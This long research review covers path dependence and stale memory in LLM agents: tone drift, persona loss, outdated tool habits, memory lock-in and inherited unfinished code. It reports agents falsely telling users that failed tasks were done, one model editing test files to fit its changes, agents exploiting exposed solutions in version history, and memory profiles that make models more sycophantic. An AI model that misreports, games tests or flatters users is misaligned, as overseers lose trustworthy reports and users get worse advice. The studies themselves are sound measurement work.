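Compaction did not reliably reset the tone. Across 169 compactions, the gap fell by an average of 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.074 to a rise of 0.019. The interval rules out a full reset, but compaction may still have had a partial effect, since a fall of 0.074 would be almost half of Claude Sonnet 5's average gap.

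A model's tone may depend more on being in the middle of a long coding session than on what happened earlier in it. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated work changed the tone about as much as the real history did. The real session also differed much more from an empty context (0.684) than from meaningless filler (0.200), so most of the difference from a fresh chat appeared even with filler alone.

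Several older Claude models became worse at following an instruction to return a single command with no introduction, and their answers grew longer. But real history helped models choose the right details for their next tool call when continuing the same task. The researchers attribute this benefit to information about the task, not the change in tone.

### What a short reminder restores

Ding and colleagues also tried to reverse the change with a scripted exchange of about 78 tokens. In it, they reminded the model that it was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, then showed it how to answer a request with a single command. They compared this with placebo exchanges that had the same structure but were on unrelated topics. The table shows Claude Sonnet 5's average scores in ten sessions.

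| Text added to the session | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.54 |
| Placebo about note headings | 1.90 |
| Placebo about unit conversions | 2.00 |
| Placebo about numbered lists | 2.16 |
| Reminder exchange | 2.91 |
| Same instructions given twice, without an example | 2.99 |

The placebos produced between 26% and 45% of the reminder's improvement, so part of the effect seems to come from any short, orderly exchange. On four strict formatting tasks, the models' pass rate was 82% with no added text, 89% with the placebo about unit conversions and 90% with the reminder.

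A high score can also mean that the model overshot its starting point rather than returned to it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.47 after filler, 0.83 after the real session and 3.00 after the reminder, well above its starting point. Claude Opus 4.1, whose tone had not drifted, rose from 0.93 to 2.77. The reminder said that the models had no preferences, and several of the questions that followed were about preferences, so the models may simply have been following a new instruction.

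### Paul's missing description

The agent Paul, which began to treat Paul as somebody else, is a cleaner test because the cause could be switched on and off. As long as the harness kept sending Paul's description, none of 46 tests failed, including a replay of the original conversation. These results count against Fraile Navarro's first suspicion, that the automated checks the harness sent at regular intervals had gradually weakened the persona.

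Without the description, the agent failed in 37 of 40 sessions, but it did not fail more often as the automated checks accumulated. It failed in all ten sessions after one check, all ten after three, seven of ten after seven, and all ten after fifteen. Only the form of the failure changed. After one check, the agent answered the user with only an automated status code in half of the sessions. After fifteen, it never did this and instead explained that the message was for Paul.

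The description had worked in 10 of 10 sessions. Restoring it also brought Paul back in all five conversations that had gone wrong, even though the mistakes were still in the history. By this measure, the hysteresis ratio is 0.

Correcting the agent in conversation was much less effective. When the user pointed out that they were talking to it on Discord, only 13 of 37 failed sessions returned to normal conversation. Even then, recovery could be superficial. When Fraile Navarro asked agents that seemed to have recovered, "who am I talking to right now?", only 1 of 18 answered as Paul, compared with 17 of 17 agents that had received the description throughout. In another test, the user left the name Paul out of the greeting. None of the ten agents showed a visible problem, but all ten said they were Claude when asked.

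The 20 sessions that followed a lively human exchange are therefore harder to interpret. None of them treated Paul as a third party, but an agent can pass that test and still identify as Claude. The experiments also used only Claude Opus 4.5 on closely related software, and compressed the automated checks into a short time.

### Which changes are hysteresis?

The models in Shnaidman's paper showed hysteresis. They kept favouring a false claim after the user withdrew it, while its text remained in the conversation.

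Paul regained the persona as soon as the description returned, so its loss was not hysteresis. Movement along the assistant axis also seems to depend mainly on the latest message, although the broker's partial recovery suggests that an earlier role can still have some influence.

The coding sessions are harder to classify. Each test question told the model to set the coding task aside, yet the more personal tone carried over into the answer. The tone persisted briefly, but the researchers did not test whether it would last through a longer conversation about something else. A better revert test would follow the coding with an hour of ordinary questions and compare the result with a session of only ordinary questions.

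Nobody has yet run the equivalent test on the opinions that changed after reading and debate. A new session would clear the text that changed them, unless the harness had saved some of its influence in a note or user profile.

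## How does stored memory lock in old ways of working?

A stored note can keep a routine going across sessions, as it did for the theatre's agent. If the harness also saves every spreadsheet booking as an example for later, the routine gains another example each time the agent follows it.

### The store-retrieve-copy loop

Many agents use records of finished tasks as examples for new ones:

1. The agent receives a task, such as a booking for a school group.
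2. The harness searches stored memory for similar tasks and adds them to the context, along with what the agent did each time.
3. The agent handles the new task in much the same way.
4. The harness stores the new task and the agent's work as another record.

The agent then has one more record to match when it makes the next school booking. Agents also copy their earlier replies within a single conversation, but these records carry over into new sessions.

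The simplest form of this loop is Pólya's urn. Suppose an agent has ten records of one kind of task, nine correct and one wrong. For each new task, the harness retrieves one record at random, the agent copies it exactly, and the harness stores the copy. Copying alone keeps the share of wrong records at 10% on average, but luck in the early retrievals has a lasting effect on each agent. An agent's share can settle at any value, and about 4% of agents would end up with more than 30% wrong.

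The expected share of correct records does fall if the agent also makes new mistakes. If it corrupts 5% of the correct records it copies and never repairs a wrong one, that share drops from 90% to about 72% by the time there are 1,000 records.

### Stored mistakes

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran this loop with three agents, mostly on GPT-4o mini. One wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks on networks of connected devices. Each began with 100 to 180 stored examples and worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks. The table shows success rates under four rules for adding records.

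| Rule for adding records | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Add everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Add what a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Add only what agrees with the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing everything was worse than storing nothing for two of the agents and made almost no difference for the third. The strictest rule worked best for all three, but it relied on an answer key as a stand-in for a human reviewer, and a working agent rarely has either for every task.

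The more closely a new task resembled one retrieved from memory, the more closely the agent's work resembled the work stored with that earlier task. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following. The correlation is weak evidence of copying, because similar tasks often have similar correct answers.

In a second, more convincing test, the driving agent retrieved the same examples, but with the stored paths replaced by correct ones. Performance improved at once, so mistakes in the examples had been affecting later work. The gap between performance with the stored paths and with the correct ones widened over time when the agent stored everything or relied on a language model's approval. It narrowed under the strictest rule, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent did slightly better with its own records than with the correct paths.

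Xiong and colleagues also tried deleting records that had led to poor results. Once the agent had used a record several times, they averaged the scores of those tasks and removed the record if the average was too low. When the scores came from the answer key, the success rate rose from 38.9% to 42.7% on hospital records and from 63.3% to 67.7% on network attacks. When they came from a language model, the success rate on network attacks fell from 60.7% to 53.1%, because inaccurate scores can also lead to good records being removed.

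Many of the deleted hospital records had looked relevant to new tasks but gave the agent little usable guidance. Removing rarely used records as well cut the agent's memory from 1,012 records to 248 without lowering its success rate.

### Tools that change without notice

In those experiments, a correct record stayed correct. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a change to a tool makes a correct record wrong. They built a small calendar, task list and mail client, each in two versions that differed in one detail. For example, one version of the calendar stored participants in a field called "attendees" and the other in "guests". In the task list, priority 1 was the highest in one version and the lowest in the other.

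The changes were silent. If an agent sent "attendees" when the calendar expected "guests", the calendar accepted the request, ignored the field and saved an event with no participants. The agent could always search the current documentation or read back what the service had stored.

Xu and colleagues compared three arms:

- no experience: the agent had not done a similar task
- valid experience: the agent had completed a similar task on the current version
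- outdated experience: the agent had completed a similar task on the other version

They ran each change in both directions, so the results don't depend on one version being easier. The six models were Qwen3.8-Flash, MiniMax-M3, Inkling, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and Muse-Glimmer-30B. In the table, "lookup" is the share of runs in which the agent searched the documentation before first trying to change anything.

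| Change and where the agent could learn of it | Success, no experience | Success, valid | Success, outdated | Lookup, no experience | Lookup, outdated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New meaning of a number, not documented | 63% | 100% | 23% | 35% | 1% |
| New meaning of a number, documented | 88% | 100% | 42% | 70% | 0% |
| New field or value, in the documentation only | 100% | 100% | 26% | 100% | 1% |
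| New field or value, also in the tool definition | 100% | 100% | 49% | 25% | 6% |

In the top row, the documentation was incomplete. For example, it might define priority as a number from 1 to 4 without specifying which end is highest. Agents without experience had to guess, while the others had learned the meaning from the user's earlier request. After a change, every agent with outdated experience used the old meaning on its first attempt, and no agent with valid experience used the wrong one. The hysteresis ratio on the first attempt is therefore 1. The final success rate was above zero because some agents checked the result and corrected it.

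Those errors are somewhat understandable, because a user had told the agents what the numbers meant and nothing in the documentation contradicted it. The errors in the bottom row are less so, because agents wrote "attendees" even though the tool definition, which the model receives with every request, listed "guests". In one GLM run, the agent noticed that the definition no longer included a field for the length of an event but used the field anyway, writing, "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same."

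Agents with earlier experience checked less, whether or not that experience was still valid. They referred to their earlier task about equally often in both cases, so their stated reasoning gave no sign that they could tell valid experience from outdated experience. They also rarely noticed that they had failed. When the documentation was complete, 347 of the 348 failed runs ended with the agent telling the user that the task was done.

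When the tool definition or documentation showed the change, agents that made the old call were far more likely to succeed if they then read back the result. They succeeded in 94 of the 97 runs with this check, compared with 1 of the 184 without it. Qwen3.8-Flash always checked, and it succeeded in 93% of runs even with incomplete documentation. MiniMax-M3 almost never checked and succeeded in 1%.

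### Notes, scripts and repeated success

In another experiment, the agents needed their memory to finish the task. For example, the earlier request might introduce two people as "my review panel", and the later one might ask for a meeting with the panel. Xu and colleagues stored the experience in four ways: in the conversation, in a memory file the agent wrote, as the three most relevant entries from that file, and as a reusable script with a note.

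| Where the experience was stored | Success, valid | Success, outdated | First attempt used the old form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 100% | 47% | 83% |
| Memory file | 99% | 72% | 37% |
| Retrieved notes | 96% | 76% | 27% |
| Script and note | 91% | 61% | 71% |

Notes caused less trouble than the full conversation. Agents with notes searched the documentation in 24% to 34% of runs, while agents with the full conversation did so in 2%. Some notes also left out the detail that had changed. Between 60% and 73% of memory files recorded the old field or value, compared with 92% of the notes that came with scripts.

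Deleting the outdated memory would have made things worse, since agents without memory succeeded in only 3% to 10% of these tasks. The notes still had the correct names for the review panel but an outdated name for the field, so an agent needs to distrust part of the memory and keep the rest.

More practice made the old habit stronger. In the original version of the task, success with outdated experience fell from 46% after one earlier task to 33% after three and 26% after ten, while lookups fell from 4% to zero. With valid experience, success stayed at 97% or higher, so the extra practice did harm only when the tool had changed.

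### What got agents to check

Xu and colleagues then tried several ways of helping agents with outdated experience in the conversation.

| What they added | Success, complete documentation | Success, incomplete documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 23% |
| Version number and update notice | 50% | – |
| Instruction in the system prompt to read the documentation | 29% | – |
| The same instruction beside the request | 99% | 25% |
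| Service returns the stored result after each change | 79% | – |
| Instruction to read back the result and fix errors | 91% | 69% |

Agents followed the system prompt instruction in 98% of the earlier tasks but in only 4% of the final ones. By then the old documentation was in the conversation, which may have made another search seem unnecessary. When the same instruction was placed beside the request, every agent searched, but this helped little when the documentation did not contain the answer. It also raised the average number of model calls from 2.9 to 3.6 when nothing had changed.

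Reading back the result was the only remedy that helped much in both settings. It took 6.5 calls per task with complete documentation and 10.6 without, compared with about 3 for an agent whose experience was still valid. This check also catches only routines that fail. The theatre's agent could check every spreadsheet booking and find no errors, because the spreadsheet still works after the card service returns.

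In many studies of memory, researchers write the agent's history themselves, which can hide the problem. Xu and colleagues wrote a history of an earlier task in which the agent made the correct call for the tool's old version and then checked the result. Agents copied the check as well as the call, and 88% succeeded after the tool changed, compared with 46% of agents that had done the earlier task themselves. Without the checking step in the written history, success fell to 58%, so that step accounted for most of the difference.

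These services were small and each changed in only one detail, whereas real updates often change several things and produce some error messages. The agents ran in a simple loop without the planning or verification steps that some harnesses add, and none of the six models was among the leading ones of late 2026. Xu and colleagues preregistered most of their predictions, but not those for incomplete documentation. They gave each agent only one task after the change, so the study does not show how long the old habit lasts.

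### Do agents notice that a memory is out of date?

Sometimes the evidence that a memory is outdated is already in the agent's records. In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 scenarios in which a user says something that implies an earlier statement is no longer true. A user who cycles to work might later mention a broken leg, or one who lives in Seattle might mention setting up utilities in a new Portland apartment.

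Chao and colleagues asked about each change in three ways. They might ask whether the user still cycles to work, request a maintenance plan for the bike the user "rides every day", or ask for a commuting plan without mentioning the bike or the leg. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the models tested, at 55.2% overall. GPT-5.4 scored 15.7%.

| Question to Gemini 3.1 Pro | Same fact changed (new city) | Related fact changed (broken leg) |
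|---|---|---|
| Is the old information still true? | 92% | 69% |
| Request that assumes it is true | 30% | 14% |
| Request that mentions neither fact | 71% | 55% |

When asked directly, the model often identified a memory as outdated, yet it went along with a request that assumed the memory was still correct. Testing an agent by asking whether its notes are current could therefore miss most of the problem.

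Adding a memory system did not reliably help. LightMem, the best of five existing systems, retrieved the new information for 77.5% of direct questions but answered more than half of those incorrectly. When new information arrived, the old record was among its three closest matches in 60.5% of cases, but LightMem marked only 3.3% of those old records for an update, so both versions stayed in memory. A prototype that resolved such conflicts as new information arrived raised GPT-4o mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%. But every scenario contained a change, so the benchmark does not measure how often such a system would discard a memory that was still correct.

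An agent may also have to decide which memories to check. Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, gave agents six one-line memories from earlier work and let them look up the original records behind two of them. One memory was a warning that a targeted discount had hurt customer retention and that the company should not use it again. A newer record had withdrawn the ban. A competitor then cut its prices, which made the discount tempting.

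The first six models, from the Claude and GPT-5.6 families, checked the discount memory in about 20% of cases, compared with the 33% expected from choosing two memories at random. When Nakayashiki removed the warning from the memory, they checked it in 67% of cases, so the warning seems to have made the matter look settled. The six models followed the outdated ban in 77% of decisions in the main experiment and in 75% in both a repeat and a second business scenario. Ten other models followed it in 63% of decisions.

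The agents almost always acted on the correction once they saw it. In the main experiment, all 32 agents that chose to check the discount memory acted on the newer record. When Nakayashiki supplied that record in place of one of the agent's choices, 145 of 150 acted on it. Agents also checked the discount memory more often when they were allowed more checks, rising from 17% of cases when they could check two memories to 89% when they could check four.

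Showing the date of the latest record made no clear difference. A rule telling agents to prefer memories that limit one of their options raised the number of decisions that followed the current record from 16 out of 150 to all 150. But this store held only three such memories, and the outdated one concerned the most tempting option. The rule might help much less in a store with hundreds of bans, most of them still in force. Nakayashiki wrote all the memories, and agents might treat their own notes differently.

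### Memories that apply somewhere else

An accurate memory can still influence a task it has nothing to do with. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models memories of a user's personal habits and then asked for unrelated professional work. In one case, a memory that the user liked to skim novels made agents more likely to choose a quick validation setting over a comprehensive one for a large merge of product catalogues.

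Memories that revealed a preference such as speed, low cost or risk shifted 38% to 83% of the critical settings towards worse values, depending on the model. Neutral memories shifted 5% to 12%. These are worst-case figures, because Dabas and colleagues repeatedly rewrote the scenarios to maximize the effect on GPT-5.2. When they gave two models memories from other scenarios that shared no wording with the task, 85% of the effect remained in Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% in GPT-5.4.

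Storage can make this worse by dropping the context in which a user expressed a preference. Three common memory systems often turned remarks about private life into general instructions. A prompt telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories reduced the share of worse settings from 50% to 33%, still well above the 7% for neutral memories. A separate filter removed every misleading memory from these scenarios, but on harder cases it kept only 61% of the relevant memories and let through 10% of the irrelevant ones.

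User profiles can also change the advice an agent gives. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 students, who sent an average of 90 messages each. They asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum, where members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as too agreeable if it did not suggest the person had done anything wrong.

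Each model answered with no history, with a student's conversations, or with a short profile drawn from those conversations. The last two columns show the estimated change in percentage points.

| Model | Too agreeable, no history | Change with conversations | Change with profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
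| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no clear change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no clear change | no clear change |

MIT's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* reports that the profile had the greatest impact, which was true of three of the five models. The profile came with an instruction to personalize the reply, while the conversations did not, so the instruction may have caused part of the increase. Adding the same instruction to the conversations would have separated its effect from the profile's. Even conversations unrelated to the student made Llama 4 Scout 15 points more agreeable and Gemini 2.5 Pro 9 points more, so some of the effect came from having any history at all.

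A profile did not have to describe the student well to have this effect. How accurately Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 mini could infer a student's personality made no clear difference to how agreeable they were. Their political explanations, however, moved closer to a student's views only when the models could infer those views. Jain and colleagues built the profiles with a simple prompting method from earlier research, so commercial memory features may behave differently.

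### Lock-in or a single mistake?

Reusing the wrong memory once is a mistake, which becomes lock-in if the reuse strengthens the memory or keeps the agent from discovering the error.

By that test, neither Dabas and colleagues nor Jain and colleagues found lock-in. A profile may affect every session that loads it, but neither team fed the agents' replies back into memory to see whether the effect grew. The effect isn't hysteresis either, because the user's preferences had not changed. An agreeable assistant might reinforce the user profile it loads, for instance if the harness recorded that the user responds well to reassurance, but that would need a separate test.

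Nakayashiki's agents each made a single decision, but over repeated decisions an outdated ban can also persist because the agent never tests it. An agent that never offers the discount won't find out that it would now work. An outdated permission is easier to correct, because acting on it produces evidence.

The agents in *Experience Rot* also made only one decision after the change, but they nearly always reported their failures as successes. A harness that stored every task the agent called successful would save the faulty call as a good example. That would create the feedback loop that Xiong and colleagues studied, in which stored mistakes accumulated. Their strict rule for adding records stopped the decline, so an outside check can break the loop if it can tell good work from bad.

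*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how an agent can recreate a bad rule after someone deletes it from memory. The theatre's manager might delete the note about the spreadsheet but leave the records of last week's bookings. When the agent next reviews those records for useful lessons, it finds thirty spreadsheet bookings and writes the same note again.

Wang and colleagues compared agents that stored such lessons with agents that wrote new guidance for each task from past records and then discarded it. Discarding the guidance raised Llama 4 Scout's success rate on household tasks from 27% to 55% and Qwen3-Coder-Next's from 93% to 96%. Both models also improved at online shopping. These results show that stored lessons can do harm, but the harm could come from agents repeatedly reading the same bad lesson rather than from recreating it. Wang and colleagues'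 evidence that agents recreate lessons is only a statistical association between earlier and later ones. Researchers could test this directly by deleting a known bad lesson, keeping the records made while the agent was using it, and counting how often the lesson returns.

Two studies from November 2026 suggest that the wording and source of a lesson matter. *When Should Agents Remember?* found that broad lessons hurt performance on other tasks more than specific ones did, and that errors accumulated as agents added lessons, even though the lessons helped with the tasks they came from. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* linked each lesson to the record behind it so that the agent could check the evidence. With these links, the share of tasks that agents solved without memory but failed with it fell from 6.5% to 4.5%. Some of those failures were ordinary variation, since an agent without memory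 also fails some tasks on a second attempt after solving them on the first.

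## How consistent are agents across many tasks and sessions?

Most studies of stored memory test an agent on a single later task. In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) gave agents up to 40 tasks in a row and cleared nothing in between. Their results show how much an agent's past changes its work when the tasks aren't designed to cause trouble.

### Up to 40 tasks in one session

The researchers ran the same tasks in two ways and graded them identically. In the fresh version, the agent started each task with an empty history and its own empty folder. In the persistent version, it worked through a sequence of tasks in one session, and its conversation history and files carried over.

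The tasks came from two existing benchmarks. GAIA2 tests personal assistants on a simulated smartphone with email, messages, a calendar and contacts. Froger and colleagues used 160 tasks that involve finding information and 95 that involve taking actions, in sequences of 4 to 20 tasks. The phone kept its state too, so a message the agent sent by mistake was still there in the next task. The tasks were ordered so that solving one correctly never made a later one impossible.

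SWE-Bench Pro asks agents to fix reported problems in real software projects. The 420 tasks came from 11 projects, with up to 40 in a sequence. Before each task, the harness restored the project's code to the version in which someone had reported the problem, so a bad fix could not damage the code for later tasks.

Each agent attempted every phone task five times and every coding task three times in each version. The table shows each agent's average success rate and the share of tasks it solved in every run.

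| Model and tasks | Average, fresh | Average, persistent | Solved in every run, fresh | Solved in every run, persistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, finding information | 87.6% | 86.2% | 70.0% | 68.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, taking actions | 83.2% | 80.2% | 67.4% | 61.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 51.0% | 50.2% | 44.0% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.4, finding information | 90.2% | 92.1% | 76.2% | 81.2% |
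| GPT-5.4, taking actions | 70.9% | 68.2% | 47.4% | 33.7% |
| GPT-5.4, coding | 53.8% | 53.6% | 44.5% | 36.9% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro, finding information | 81.3% | 76.0% | 58.8% | 42.5% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro, taking actions | 70.1% | 63.8% | 38.9% | 30.5% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro, coding | 50.4% | 44.3% | 41.2% | 30.5% |

Across the three sets of tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 lost an average of 1.7 points, GPT-5.4 lost 0.3 and DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 5.9. DeepSeek's losses on coding and on finding information are statistically clear, but its loss on taking actions is not.

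The share of tasks solved in every run fell in eight of the nine rows, sometimes with little change in the average score. GPT-5.4's average on the coding tasks was almost the same in both versions, and it solved 60.2% of them at least once in each version. But the share it solved in only some runs rose from 15.7% to 23.3%, so someone who relied on it for a particular fix would have found it less dependable.

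Path dependence is a plausible cause of this inconsistency. Three fresh runs start a task with the same context, but three persistent runs reach it with different histories. Froger and colleagues did not test this explanation. A tester could save a session just before a task, run the task several times from copies of that session, and compare the results with runs from separate sessions. If the copies agreed more often than the separate sessions did, differences in history would account for some of the inconsistency. Every sequence also had a fixed order, so the study does not show whether a different order would have changed the results.

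On the phone tasks, Froger and colleagues found no clear relationship between a task's place in the sequence and the change in performance. But a smaller model, Muse Glimmer-30B, got worse as its coding sequences went on. Its average was 45.8% in fresh sessions and 25.6% in persistent ones. Later in a sequence, it ran almost no tests and more often submitted no change to the code.

Newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI were already available when the paper came out, so these figures may not describe the best agents of December 2026.

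### Less work from the second task onwards

The three larger models all produced 20% to 60% less output per task in persistent sessions, whether or not their scores changed. On the phone tasks, the drop began with the second task, when the context was still far from full, so a lack of space cannot explain it.

On the coding tasks, the models opened 24% to 32% fewer files and began editing sooner than when they started fresh. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, this reflected useful memory of the project, and their average scores stayed within a point of their scores when starting fresh.

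DeepSeek v4 Pro cut its output the most, by 60%, and made broad edits early. It also edited existing test files to fit its changes 542 times, compared with 56 in fresh sessions. It spent about two turns per task mainly on testing in both conditions, but the share of its turns spent this way roughly doubled, from 3.5% to 7.3%, because it took only 28 turns per task instead of 58.

In a persistent session, an agent can also carry a way of cheating from one task to the next. In an early trial that Froger and colleagues left out of their results, a setup error exposed the correct solutions in the project's hidden version history. The agents found them during the first tasks and were solving every task by the third. This never happened in the fresh version, because each reset erased what the agent had discovered. Testing only single tasks could therefore miss a loophole that an agent would exploit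 in a longer session.

### The script that stopped at 130 contacts

In persistent sessions, agents used Python scripts for more of their phone work. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share of tool calls that ran Python rose from 2.1% to 8.9%. The scripts stayed in the agent's folder and were available for later tasks.

One agent wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130. For a user with 200 contacts, it would leave out the last 70 without producing an error. Later tasks reused the script, including its limit. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a safer version, which read the total number of contacts from the app and kept fetching until it had them all.

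Froger and colleagues looked at 1,574 persistent-session runs that used a script to collect records page by page. Runs with a fixed limit succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for runs with a completeness check.

The fixed limit may not explain the 9.5-point gap, because the comparison combines different models and tasks. Suppose one model succeeds 90% of the time and another 70%, whichever kind of script they use. If the stronger model accounts for 36% of the runs with a fixed limit and about 84% of the runs with a check, the success rates will be 77% with the limit and 87% with the check, even though the limit has no effect. Replacing the limit with a check in a copy of the session and repeating the same later tasks would measure the limit's effect directly.

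The agents in *Experience Rot* relied on calls that had been correct until a tool changed, but the contacts script may have been incomplete when the agent wrote it. Its reuse is path dependence either way, because an agent given a different first task might have written a different script. The reuse would be hysteresis only if the script's limit had once covered the whole list and the agent kept using the script after the list grew past that limit.

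### Inheriting unfinished work

Restoring the code before each task protected the agents in *No Reset* from their earlier mistakes. In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) left such mistakes in place. They had three inexpensive models attempt tasks from the benchmarks DeepSWE, which involves changing a software project, and Terminal-Bench, which involves operating a whole computer through typed commands. They kept 198 attempts in which the model declared the task complete but hidden tests failed.

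Another agent then received the original request and the files as the first agent had left them. It had no conversation history and no warning that anyone had tried the task before. For comparison, the same agent also attempted the task from a clean start.

| Agent | DeepSWE, clean start | DeepSWE, inherited work | Terminal-Bench, clean start | Terminal-Bench, inherited work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
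| GPT-6-Sol | 65.6% | 33.5% | 71.4% | 36.5% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 72.2% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 14.3% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 68.9% | 15.4% | 38.1% | 14.3% |
| Kimi-K2.8-Preview | 57.8% | 13.0% | 42.9% | 20.6% |
| Qwen-3.8-Flash | 51.1% | 30.6% | 33.3% | 12.7% |

Every agent did much worse with inherited work, even though that work was often nearly finished. The typical inherited DeepSWE attempt already passed 98.4% of the hidden tests. A good score from a clean start did not predict a good score with inherited work. Gemini-3.8-Flash had the highest DeepSWE score from a clean start but came third with inherited work, behind Qwen-3.8-Flash, which had the lowest score from a clean start.

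Gemini-3.8-Flash also failed 75.4% of the time on DeepSWE tasks that it had solved from a clean start. Part of that figure comes from ordinary variation between attempts, so the table, which includes all the tasks, is better evidence.

Agents mostly left the inherited mistakes alone. In 59% to 88% of failed DeepSWE runs, depending on the agent, the same tests failed at the end as at the beginning. From a clean start, the same agents passed 73% to 88% of those tests. They could have discarded the inherited changes and restarted from the original code, but none did. In failed runs, they kept 86% to 99% of the lines the first model had written.

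The first model's omissions were especially persistent. Some tasks required changes to files that it had never touched. Agents that started clean changed those files in 41% to 48% of runs. Agents that inherited the first model's work often opened the files but changed them in only 7% to 15% of runs.

Li and colleagues call this pattern "acceptance bias." The agent decides what is left to do based on the existing work, without checking that work against the request. In one run, Gemini-3.8-Flash inherited an attempt that failed 11 hidden tests. It read the changes, ran the project's own tests, which all passed, and submitted the work without editing any files. Its final message was, "I have implemented the requested encryption package."

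Finding a small mistake in someone else's code may also be harder than writing new code, and this seems to be part of the problem for GPT-6-Sol. In 11 of 30 failed runs that the researchers read, it identified the mistake and tried to fix it. Gemini-3.8-Flash, Qwen-3.8-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash each did so in at most 2 of 30. But difficulty does not explain why an agent would submit inherited work unchanged when it could have started again and probably done better.

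The agents in *SWE-Residual* inherited files but no conversation, so files alone can be enough to change the outcome. The fund-manager experiments could not show this because their newer models inherited both a conversation and a portfolio. All of the unfinished work in *SWE-Residual* came from other models, so the study does not show whether an agent would accept its own unfinished work as readily. It also does not show how much a simple warning that the work was incomplete would help.

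### Old facts in new sessions

AI companions, which chat with the same person for weeks or months, depend on stored memory to keep track of the relationship. If a companion gets a fact from an earlier session wrong, it might have failed to store the fact, failed to retrieve it, or used an older version even though the current one was in its context.

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, focused on failures to use current information that was already in the context. In their first test, they gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash all the evidence it needed, and it still got 36 of 306 questions wrong. Judge models attributed 16 of those failures to an outdated or incomplete version of the facts. That is about 5% of all the questions and may be an overestimate, because human reviewers attributed failures to outdated facts less often than the judge models did.

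They then wrote 234 scenarios in which facts change over many sessions. In the theatre, for example, the manager might say that the hall has 120 seats and needs one usher for every 60, then add 60 seats in a later session. An agent that still schedules two ushers instead of three has remembered its earlier answer but has not recalculated it.

Each question had a correct answer, a trap answer that a careless reader would give, and one or two other wrong answers. The model did not see these options. The table compares a model given the whole conversation with one that uses StateMem, a memory system that Fan and colleagues built. StateMem stores each fact separately, marks facts that newer ones have replaced, and flags conclusions that depended on the replaced facts.

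| Model and method | Correct answer | Trap answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whole conversation | 14.9% | 64.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, StateMem | 36.3% | 49.1% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B, whole conversation | 14.9% | 65.5% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B, StateMem | 23.3% | 64.3% |

The conversations were only about 3,000 to 15,000 tokens long, so the difficulty probably came more from the questions than from the length. The researchers designed the scenarios to catch careless readers, so the scores don't show how often agents make these mistakes in ordinary use. Both models were also relatively small and answered without reasoning first. In a separate test of 50 questions, turning on DeepSeek's reasoning made no clear difference.

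StateMem has an advantage here too, because its design and the scenarios are based on the same ideas about what goes wrong. But a simpler method also worked. Fan and colleagues had models list the changes to each relevant value in order before answering. Across six memory and retrieval systems, this raised accuracy by 15 to 32 points more than a general instruction to extract relevant facts from the same text.

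Fan and colleagues' scenarios, unlike the *STALE* benchmark, included questions for which the earlier answer was still correct and a system could err by discarding it. Most systems did well on these, and StateMem answered about 87% correctly with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The most common error was keeping an old value for too long.

### Persona, recall and task success

A single test of consistency can miss changes in other parts of an agent's behaviour. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) studied models playing assigned characters through long conversations. As the conversations went on, the models matched their characters' knowledge and style less closely and stayed in role less consistently, especially when the conversation was about completing a task. Yet their accuracy on IFBench, a test of following instructions, mostly did not change significantly.

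Conversely, the theatre's agent might keep its friendly tone and remember every customer's name while continuing to enter bookings in the wrong place. An agent may also recall a fact without acting on it. A tester should therefore score persona, recall and task success separately, and compare each score with a fresh agent's.

Combining such measures can hide a serious failure. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposes an Agent Stability Index that combines 12 of them, including answer similarity, tool choice, reply length and how often a human has to step in. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect stability, and drift counts as detected when the index stays below 0.75.

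The human-intervention measure is one of three in a group that makes up 20% of the index, so its weight is 0.20 / 3 = 0.067. If it fell from 1 to 0 and the other measures stayed at 1, the index would fall only to 0.93, so an agent that needed constant correction could still count as stable.

The index can also count improvement as drift. In *No Reset*, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote shorter answers, used different tools and opened fewer files as it became familiar with a project, and its accuracy did not drop. Several of Rath's measures would score those changes as instability. The index therefore needs a separate measure of whether the work is still correct.

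### The simulated figures in "Agent Drift"

*Agent Drift* reports that drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions, and that task success fell from 87.3% in stable systems to 50.6% in drifting ones. It also reports that human interventions rose from 0.31 to 0.98 per task.

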